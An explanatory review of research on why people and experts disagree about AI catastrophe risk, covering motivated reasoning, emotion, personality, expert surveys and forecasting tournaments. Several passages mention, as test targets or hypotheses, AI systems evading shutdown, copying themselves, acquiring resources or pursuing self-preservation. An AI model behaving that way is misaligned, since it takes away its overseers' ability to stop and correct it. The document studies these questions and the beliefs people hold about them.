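| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83% |

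The correct answer is AI, because a larger share of its applicants were satisfied. Participants did not see the last column, so they had to compare the ratios themselves. Anyone who looked only for the largest number of satisfied people would choose the clerks.

Another group saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better. Two more groups saw the numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to prefer either answer. The second experiment used the same method to compare self-driving with conventional cars on safety, and AI with psychiatric experts on predicting whether released prisoners would commit another serious crime.

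Before the task, participants completed a questionnaire on their favourable views of AI, such as finding it useful or exciting, and their unfavourable ones, such as finding it unsafe or sinister. Hemesath and Tepe then calculated how well the correct answer suited each person's attitudes.

With the neutral labels, attitudes to AI did not affect how often people were right about the permits. When the table named AI and the clerks, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer chose it about 20 percentage points more often than people who saw neutral labels. People whose attitudes strongly opposed it chose it less often, by more than 20 points. The results for cars were similar. For prisoners, people did worse when the answer was unwelcome but no better when it was welcome. Views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had a clear effect only in the prisoner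 case, where an unwelcome answer reduced accuracy by up to 15 points.

People who like AI weren't simply better or worse at arithmetic, because the difference would have appeared in the neutral tables too. Inattention alone would make people less accurate but wouldn't tie their mistakes to their opinions, and Hemesath and Tepe also removed people who failed an attention check.

Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation. There were only two possible answers, and people who saw the permit tables were right just 52 per cent of the time on average, so many of them probably could not work out the answer. Suppose 40 per cent of people guess. With neutral labels, half of these guessers are right by luck. If they instead choose whichever answer fits their opinion of AI, all of them are right when the correct answer suits that opinion and none are when it does not. This moves accuracy 20 percentage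 points up or down, about as much as Hemesath and Tepe found, even if nobody misreads a table because of what they want to be true.

A strong prior can also lead an unbiased person to the "wrong" answer. In the car question, people had to say which type they thought was more reliable, based on the information. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that conventional cars are more reliable puts the odds that self-driving cars are more reliable at one to nine. If the table favours self-driving cars by a likelihood ratio of 3, those odds rise to one to three, and she still thinks conventional cars are probably more reliable. The evidence in the prisoner case was even weaker. The numbers were the same as for the permits, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

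Hemesath and Tepe note that people may treat the table as information from a source they can doubt. They suggest telling some readers it comes from an independent scientific body and others that it comes from a partisan think tank. A simpler improvement would be to ask what percentage of applicants in the table were satisfied, and to pay for correct answers. The right answer would then not depend on a reader's opinion of AI.

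The study also measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so it can't separate the effect of hoping that AI works from the effect of believing that it does. It is good evidence that opinions about AI affect how people interpret simple figures about public services, but much weaker evidence about how people judge catastrophic risk, because that risk can't be read from a table.

### The experiment that is missing

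None of these researchers randomly varied what people wanted to be true about AI. More recent work still focuses on the information people receive. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registered plan for an experiment in June 2026, randomly assigns people to different videos and to different information about capital. A direct test would vary what people want to be true while keeping the evidence the same, as Engelmann and colleagues did with their striped patches.

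For example, an independent laboratory could test whether an AI system obeys all of 100 instructions to shut down, and keep the result secret. Participants would each receive £20 and read the same report on how similar systems had behaved. A random draw would divide them into three groups. One would lose the money if the system had failed the test, another would lose it if the system had passed, and the third would keep it either way. Everyone would estimate the probability that the system had passed.

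If people who needed the system to pass gave it a 70 per cent chance of passing and people who needed it to fail gave it 60 per cent, the 10-point difference would come from what they wanted, because they were assigned to the groups at random. Comparing both groups with the one that had nothing at stake would show whether one wish distorted beliefs more than the other.

Participants would need to know that the draw was random, or they might take their stake as a hint about the result. They should also earn money for accurate estimates, but then someone who will lose £20 if the system fails could insure herself by overstating the chance of failure. People may have done something similar in the gain version of Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment. To remove this incentive, the experimenters could pay each person either for accuracy or according to the stake, and choose which at random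 after everyone had answered.

Varying the timing of the draw could show how the motive affects beliefs. Half the participants would learn their stake before reading the report and half afterwards. If only those who learned it beforehand showed a gap, the motive was probably affecting what people noticed or remembered. If both groups showed the same gap, it was more likely affecting how they used the evidence once they had it.

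Such an experiment would not need to be unusually large. If estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 1,100 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. Splitting the groups by timing would require more people.

The main weakness is that the prospect of losing £20 is nothing like the fear of extinction. A gap would show that wishes can distort judgements about the safety of AI, but not how far they distort anyone's P(doom). The absence of a gap might only mean that the stake was too small. Researchers could create a larger and longer-lasting interest by giving randomly chosen people shares in AI companies for a year, which would put them in a position more like that of people who work in the industry. But the new shareholders would probably read more about AI than everyone else, so the two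 groups would no longer be judging the same evidence.

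## Studies of emotion and personality

Many researchers have measured people's feelings about AI, or their personalities, and compared these with their beliefs about it. Much of this work relies on the affect heuristic, the use of feelings to judge risks and benefits. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their rating of the risks, although they had read nothing about the risks. The researchers proposed that reading about the benefits made people feel better about the technology, and that people then used this feeling to judge the risks.

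In their 2001 "risk as feelings" hypothesis, George Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people's feelings about a danger often conflict with their own estimate of it, and that their behaviour then tends to follow the feelings. Feelings depend heavily on how vivid and immediate a danger is and much less on how probable it is. Someone can therefore put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and feel nothing, so calm is not good evidence of a low estimate.

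### How feelings about risk and benefit combine

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 German adults about things AI might do within ten years. The study appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2025. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements on how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

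| In ten years, AI ... | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| knows my secrets | 18 | 46 | −35 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | 15 | −20 | −28 |
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |

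The riskier a statement about AI seemed, the less useful people found it (correlation −0.52). People who saw more risk in AI in general also saw less benefit (correlation −0.64). Brauner and colleagues call this a cognitive bias in which people play down the benefits of whatever they find risky.

The negative correlation between ratings of AI's danger and usefulness doesn't establish bias. Misuse by criminals is both dangerous and useless to most people, so a list with many statements like it will produce a negative correlation without any bias. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of statements may have had this effect. That choice can't easily explain why individuals differ, but their beliefs about the technology can. An AI system that misses one cancer in five is more dangerous and less useful than one that misses one in a hundred, so someone who thinks AI makes many mistakes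 should rate it worse on both. Finucane's experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed what people knew about either risk or usefulness and measured how they rated the other.

Ratings of risk and usefulness together predict the overall rating very well, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation between statements. Leaving out two small terms, the formula is

overall = 0.67 × usefulness − 0.49 × risk.

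For "destroys humanity" this gives about −40, close to the actual −43. Usefulness has the larger weight. In Dolan (2025), *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Philipp Brauner suggests that showing people the benefits of AI may increase its acceptance more than reducing its risks would. But usefulness and the overall rating correlate at 0.90, so people may hardly have distinguished the two questions.

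The participants rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less negative than AI knowing their secrets, less risky than AI making hiring decisions, and less useless than AI creating art that sells for money. Few people would defend these rankings on reflection. Some participants may have rated extinction mildly because they considered it unlikely. Others probably reacted to each phrase in a second or two, and Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures quick evaluations rather than careful ones. Either way, such ratings are a poor guide to what people believe about extinction.

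The study also gives a rough check for wishful thinking. If people generally believed what they liked, they should have rated welcome developments as more likely, but the correlation between how welcome and how likely they rated developments was only 0.05. This is weak evidence against wishful thinking, because the unwelcome developments on the list may actually be more probable, such as criminals misusing AI, which already happens. In that case, an unbiased public might have produced a negative correlation, and wishful thinking could have raised it to about zero.

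### When fear makes people dismiss a warning

The extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte proposed in 1992, tries to specify when fear raises an estimate of risk and when it lowers one. Without that, a theory that allows both effects could explain any result. In the model, people who hear a warning judge how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. They act against the danger if they think they can, and otherwise try to get rid of the fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

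*Hope in the Depths of Despair* tested part of this model with warnings about genital warts and information about the vaccine that prevents them. Believing that the vaccine worked raised people's hope more when they saw the threat as greater, and hopeful people were more inclined to protect themselves. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from an AI catastrophe, so the model implies that frightening warnings about it will often lead to denial.

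In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an online post about her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna describes an experiment in which she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

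The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most, and the hopeful one raised them the least. Among people who read the frightening article, 9 per cent called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If many people had responded to fear with denial, the "extremely low" share should have been at least as large as the control group's.

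Readers found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. This could be a mild form of denial, but an article that mentions only dangers may also deserve less trust than one that mentions what people are doing about them. The hopeful article also gave readers a reason to lower their estimates, because successful safety work would make a catastrophe less likely, so comparing the articles does not isolate the effect of emotion. Johanna tried to isolate it by asking people what they had felt, and found that fear went with higher ratings of risk. But readers convinced by the arguments would report both, even if their fear had no effect on their ratings. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

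One reader commented under the post that he knew a superintelligent AI was far scarier than a snake, but that the snake would make him act immediately. Loewenstein and colleagues described this gap between how people feel about a risk and how they estimate it. His inaction on AI would look like denial to an observer, although he accepts the risk.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes integral emotions, which come from what a person is judging, from incidental ones, which come from something else. It describes integral emotions as a defensible input to judgement. An experiment on bias should therefore use incidental emotions. Researchers could show some people a frightening film about sharks and then ask everyone for their P(doom). If the film raised viewers' answers, the increase could not come from anything they had learned about AI.

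Researchers have used this method to study gambling. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* describes an experiment in which people saw pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each choice. The pleasant pictures made them take fewer risks when the options were described as losses. As the title indicates, fear and anger can also have opposite effects. Someone angry with AI companies may judge the risks quite differently from someone afraid of their products, so a study of AI that grouped both as "negative emotion" might find no effect because the two cancelled out.

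People may also react defensively to AI's abilities rather than its dangers. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin report that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This looks like the attachment to human superiority that Turing suspected. But someone without that attachment might also change their ratings, because language distinguishes people less once machines can use it. The ratings also concern what makes someone human rather than how risky AI is, and a person who decides that love matters more than logic can still expect a machine without love to be dangerous.

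### Who worries about AI

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. They asked a randomly chosen group to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Everyone also completed questionnaires on personality, loneliness, self-esteem and social life.

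Guingrich and Graziano report in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* that neurotic and lonely people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people, people comfortable with technology and people with better "social health", a measure that combined sociability, social competence and self-esteem, had more favourable views. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

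The wording of that statement may account for part of the link with neuroticism. Neuroticism includes a tendency to worry, so if two people both think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will take over the world, the more anxious one might agree with the statement while the calmer one disagrees. Asking respondents for a percentage as well would show whether temperament affects their estimate or only how much the risk troubles them.

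The survey is also a poor guide to current opinion. *Growing Public Pessimism About AI Contrasts with Expert Optimism*, by jcbritton, reports that 55 per cent of Americans in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible problems with AI, and three quarters had an average answer above "somewhat concerned". These questions differ from Guingrich and Graziano's, so the figures don't measure how far opinion has moved since 2023. But adults' personalities change little in eleven months, so the 11-point rise must have some other cause, such as news or experience. Temperament may still help explain why some people are more worried than others at a given time.

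Other studies have linked attitudes towards AI to different traits. In *Affective neuroscience theory and attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Montag, Ali and Davis (2024) report that among 351 people, fear of AI was particularly associated with a general tendency towards sadness. Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025) compared British and Arab samples in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors*. According to PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, extraverted and conscientious people had more positive views in the Arab sample, while agreeable people did in the British one. Schepman and Rodway (2022), however, found more positive attitudes among introverts.

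Some of these links may be due to chance. A researcher who tests ten unrelated traits at the usual 5 per cent level has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" link where none exists. Results that reappear in several samples deserve more trust. Liebherr and colleagues found in both of their samples that people who felt in control of their own lives were more likely to think AI was good for their well-being.

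People's views of AI may also depend more on their other opinions than on their temperament. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of surveys from many countries, finds that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicts favourable views of AI more consistently than any other factor it considers. Someone who thinks vaccines and electricity made life better may reasonably expect the same of AI, without being a cheerful person. But this belief improves the prediction only modestly. Without it, the statistical model's chance of ranking a randomly chosen supporter of AI above a randomly chosen opponent falls by about two percentage points.

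### A scale for looking away

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described a "pessimism-aversion trap", in which people, particularly technology elites, look away from dark possibilities because they are afraid to confront them. The psychologist Christian Montag and colleagues turned this idea into a questionnaire in *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025). They define "AI pessimism aversion" as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers, and they measured it in an international sample of 543 people.

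People score higher on the questionnaire if they agree that fears about AI are exaggerated, but that opinion is "overly" optimistic only if the fears are justified. An engineer who agrees after spending a year studying the arguments for catastrophe and finding them weak would get the same score as someone who agrees but avoids thinking about the subject.

Researchers could also create an opposite scale for "AI optimism aversion", defined as an overly gloomy view that neglects AI's benefits, and measure it by asking whether people think the promised benefits are exaggerated. A sceptic who thinks AI is much less powerful than either its promoters or its critics claim would score high on both scales, and so count as biased towards both comfort and gloom.

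The results fit the simpler interpretation that the questionnaire measures how much people like AI. Scores on it overlapped strongly with answers to single questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI. People with an internal locus of control, who see themselves as in control of their lives, had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion accounted for part of this link in the researchers' statistical model. But if pessimism aversion is largely another name for a positive attitude, that explanation is partly circular.

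The link with control is also surprising if the questionnaire measures denial. In Witte's model, people deny a threat when they feel unable to do anything about it, so those who feel in control should have less need to deny it, but here they scored higher. Feeling in control of one's own life is different from feeling able to influence AI, so the result isn't conclusive, but it fits optimism better than it fits fear. The researchers had also expected people who dislike risk to score lower on pessimism aversion, but found the two more or less independent.

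To test whether people avoid information about AI's dangers, researchers need to observe their behavior, because someone can think the fears are exaggerated and still read and remember the case for them. Researchers could offer participants a choice between an article on AI's dangers and one of equal length on its benefits, or show everyone both and ask a week later what they remembered.

Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, looked for denial in interviews with 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Each read one of three invented stories, about a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout caused by an AI system, and later a related newspaper headline. Before and after, they rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 10.

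The researchers expected denial but mostly found resignation. Participants knew about threats to jobs and privacy but pushed them into the background because they felt unable to do anything. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" Their average agreement that AI presents significant risks to privacy was already 7.9 before they read anything, so there was little denial to find. Agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.7 to 3.3 after the story. This was the only change that would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight statements. The study had no control group, every story was negative, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

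Such a small study can't show how common resignation is, but it describes a response that other surveys could miss. The theory of anticipatory utility predicts that people will hold the most comforting beliefs about dangers they can do least about, yet these people felt powerless and remained gloomy. Perhaps putting the danger out of mind relieved their distress enough that they didn't need to disbelieve in it.

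Meier and colleagues' study is also circular, because its categories allow almost any opinion about AI to count as a sign of denial or bias. In their questionnaire, they treat agreement that AI poses no real threat to humanity as relevant to denial. When a participant said that AI would mainly benefit his work and that he saw no significant risk, they classed this as optimism bias. They attributed confirmation bias to participants who held on to their initial anxieties, and status quo bias to one who preferred to pay a person to think about a project rather than have a machine do it.

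Researchers who study worry can make the opposite assumption, that the worry is well founded. *Born to Fear the Machine*, a study of genetic and environmental influences on attitudes to AI, uses a questionnaire that separates unease ("Robots scare me") from worries about society ("Robots may make us even lazier"). Separating feelings from judgements is useful, but the questionnaire's term for the worries about society is "rational worries", which builds in that assumption.

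### Temperament as cause, effect or advantage

Even a reliable correlation between temperament and beliefs about AI doesn't show which causes the other. Anxious people may see more danger in AI, but someone who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone may also grow anxious, and lonely if her friends don't want to hear about it. A third factor, such as a person's circumstances, could also cause both. A worker with an insecure job and little money has reason to feel anxious and to fear new technology. Someone with savings and many friends may accurately feel that she is largely in control of her life. Surveying the same people several times could show whether the anxiety or the belief came first.

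A correlation between temperament and estimates of AI risk does not show whose estimates are more accurate, because that depends on what the evidence warrants. Suppose calm people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent on average, and anxious people put it at 10 per cent. If the evidence warrants 2 per cent, the anxious people are too pessimistic. If it warrants 10 per cent, the calm people are too optimistic. If it warrants 30 per cent, both groups are too optimistic, but the anxious people are closer to the right answer.

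Worriers may notice real dangers that others overlook, and contented people may be better at ignoring false alarms. Labels such as "neurotic" and "lonely" for the anxious group, or "pessimism aversion" for the calm group, therefore don't establish which group is biased. Researchers could find out for nearer events by measuring people's temperament, collecting their forecasts about AI for the next year or two, and checking which group was more accurate. The test would need many separate questions, because a single surprising year could make either group seem accurate by chance.

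## Surveys and debates of AI experts

AI experts know more about the technology than the public does, but they also have more at stake in it, so their opinions could be better informed, more biased, or both. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that Pew ran between August and October 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and the other of 1,013 people in the United States who had written or presented work at any of 21 AI conferences.

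| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

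### Knowledge, self-interest and selection

Experts may be more optimistic because they understand better what AI can do. They may also be motivated to be optimistic, since people who have spent ten years building a technology would find it painful to conclude that it does harm. But the 76 per cent of experts who expected to benefit personally were not necessarily biased, because skill in AI was valuable in 2024 and most of them were probably right about their own prospects.

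Selection into the field could produce the same gap without extra knowledge or a motive. Suppose a fifth of students are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are four times as likely as other students to make a career of it. Half the people in the field will then be enthusiasts, even if nobody changes their mind after joining. It is sensible for people to work on a technology they think will do good. But selection doesn't show that their enthusiasm was justified, and wishful thinking could have affected it before they chose a career.

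The experts were not optimistic about everything. They were as worried as the public about inaccurate information and far more likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. About half or more also expected fewer jobs for software engineers, whose work is similar to that of many of the experts. A general wish to think well of AI would not predict these answers, but they are compatible with a narrower wish to think well of one's own work.

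Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Both groups had presented or published work on AI, so neither knowledge of the field nor a career in it obviously explains the gap. The women may have worked on different topics, since the conferences ranged from engineering to ethics. They may also have had reason to expect less from the technology. Three quarters of the experts thought that AI designers take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 per cent said the same about women's perspectives.

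The difference between employers looks more like self-interest. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. But company employees also see more of how companies behave, and people who distrust these companies are less likely to work for them. A study that followed doctoral students into their first jobs could test whether selection explains the gap by checking if those who joined companies already trusted them more before applying. If their trust rose only after they joined, something about the job would be the cause, but it could be either the salary or what they learned there.

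### The same questions put to researchers and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, to rate the same statements about AI's next ten years that 1,100 German adults had rated. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating was 19 for risk and 15 for usefulness, compared with 35 and −5 for the public. Risk also had less influence on the experts' overall opinion of each development, which Brauner and colleagues think may come from the experts' familiarity with AI.

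The experts gave "destroys humanity" an average likelihood rating of −76, and the public gave it −20. On the original six-point scale, these averages are about 1.6 and 3.0. The gap is large, but each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts can have rated this one. The scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen" rather than from 0 to 100 per cent, so a researcher who saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction might well choose the lowest point. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) dates the answers to early 2023, so they describe what people thought soon after ChatGPT appeared.

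Experts who viewed the developments on their list more favourably also tended to think them more likely, which resembles wishful thinking. The correlation was 0.39 among experts but only 0.04 among the public. However, someone who thinks AI works well has reason both to expect its benefits and to welcome them. Chance may also have contributed, because each person saw a different random selection of statements. An expert asked about better health but not the destruction of humanity would have seemed to view AI's effects as both better and more likely than a colleague asked the reverse. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not capture people's motives.

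### Experts who have not read about the danger

Experts also disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their opinions fell into two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others expecting it to become an agent beyond human control.

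Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew less about it were more likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which concerns how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

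Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but some researchers may leave the papers unread because they dread the conclusion or don't want to doubt their own work. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but this doesn't show that learning the terms would persuade its critics.

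The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement. A few safety researchers may have produced much of this correlation. The sample included at most about ten, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also knew the terms well, their answers could create a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among everyone else.

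Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped to separate these explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts, three of which warned about the dangers of technology, and then asked for their opinions again. If sceptics hadn't heard the arguments, reading one should have changed some minds. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Field mentions defensiveness as a possible reason. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The texts were also short excerpts, which convey much less than the wider literature.

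Respondents who wanted AGI soon also agreed more strongly that we can always turn AI off. Their average agreement was 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would prudence, because people who think AI can reliably be turned off have less reason to delay it.

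### Who answers a survey about AI risk

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent took part, a response rate he describes as similar to those of other surveys of AI experts. The best-known of these are by the research group AI Impacts. Its 2023 survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, roughly 15 per cent of those contacted. According to Field, about 40 per cent of respondents to that survey saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. Critics have objected to its response rate, arguing that researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on such a questionnaire.

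A modest difference in willingness to respond could skew the survey's results. Suppose 30 per cent of all researchers hold a particular view, and 20 per cent of them answer the survey, compared with 13 per cent of their colleagues. About 40 per cent of respondents will then hold that view. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers had little chance to select themselves by their opinions, because they were paid to take part and given few clues about the content beforehand. These precautions should reduce the problem, though anyone who knew of AI Impacts could have guessed the subject. The low response rate also doesn't show the direction of any bias, since researchers may have ignored the invitation either because they think the question silly or because they find it distressing.

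Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, it would cover only people who chose to work on AI. People who are enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to join the field, and researchers who are worried about it may be more likely to answer surveys. Nobody knows how far these selection effects cancel out, so expert opinion can't be taken at face value, whether it is calm or alarmed.

### Forecasters and experts try to persuade each other

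From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants made forecasts and, unlike in a survey, exchanged arguments. They included 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", who have an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, usually over months or a few years. Participants had incentives to write persuasive explanations. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

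Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although the two often agreed about AI in the near term. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that this was because many participants may never have encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them.

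The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts were recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read, talked and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

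| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of a wider set of terrible outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
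| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

Both groups had enough time, and each understood its opponents' arguments well enough to summarise them well, which counts against Alexander's explanation. The two groups' medians moved by similar proportions in odds, with the concerned group's falling by a quarter and the sceptics' rising by a fifth. The concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points, but this need not mean that the sceptics were more stubborn. An unbiased sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12 to 20 per cent.

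Some of the changes in estimates had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Little of the gap came from differing predictions that could be checked by 2030. The question whose answer would narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 per cent. Learning how AI affected economic growth, an often debated question,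 would not greatly change either group's estimate of the risk.

The groups disagreed more about the long run. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans reached their continents.

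Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. People who deny a danger to escape their fear of it would be unlikely to say this. But the sceptics' answers about the next thousand years are consistent with a subtler way of comforting themselves. Someone who dreads a catastrophe can get relief by expecting it after their own death, and the sceptics placed a far larger share of their probability there than the concerned group did. A belief that the world changes slowly would also lead them to expect trouble later. Some of the apparent agreement between the groups over a thousand years also comes from the wording of the question, which included outcomes much milder than extinction.

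Rosenberg and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning as one possible reason thoughtful people converged so little. They also found that a strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think the more likely explanation is that participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though conformity is also possible.

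A reader who commented on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project, argued that the concerned experts had a stronger motive for their view than the superforecasters had for theirs. If the experts are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The reader identified a real incentive but overlooked one on the other side. Superforecasters owe their reputation to a way of thinking that favours precedent, and accepting the case for catastrophe would mean admitting that this way of thinking fails on the most important question.

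Another reader proposed a more useful check, which is to see whether the concerned group trusts theoretical arguments with many steps on every subject or only about AI. That group gave such arguments more weight than the sceptics, who distrusted them as a guide to the future. Trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading, while trusting them on every subject would be a general habit of mind, which may be good or bad. The same check applies to the sceptics, who might accept long chains of reasoning when the conclusions are reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the questions it would like to study, but so far it has observed only 22 people, whom it chose because they disagreed.

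### Arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two people checked 200 of these arguments and found none that the models had invented. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

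The models then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, each made up of an optimistic argument and a pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For each of these, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which do not merely follow from another disagreement. The table compares how often each kind of root disagreement occurred with how often it would have occurred if people disagreed about each kind of statement in proportion to how often they made it.

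| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks of advanced AI are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a catastrophic failure.

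Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. The dispute is about forecasts and causes, but wishes could still influence it, because people would rarely present a wish as a value in an argument. If Kunda is right that people build a case they could defend to a neutral observer, someone who can't bear the thought of extinction will not offer that as a reason, but will sincerely forecast slow progress.

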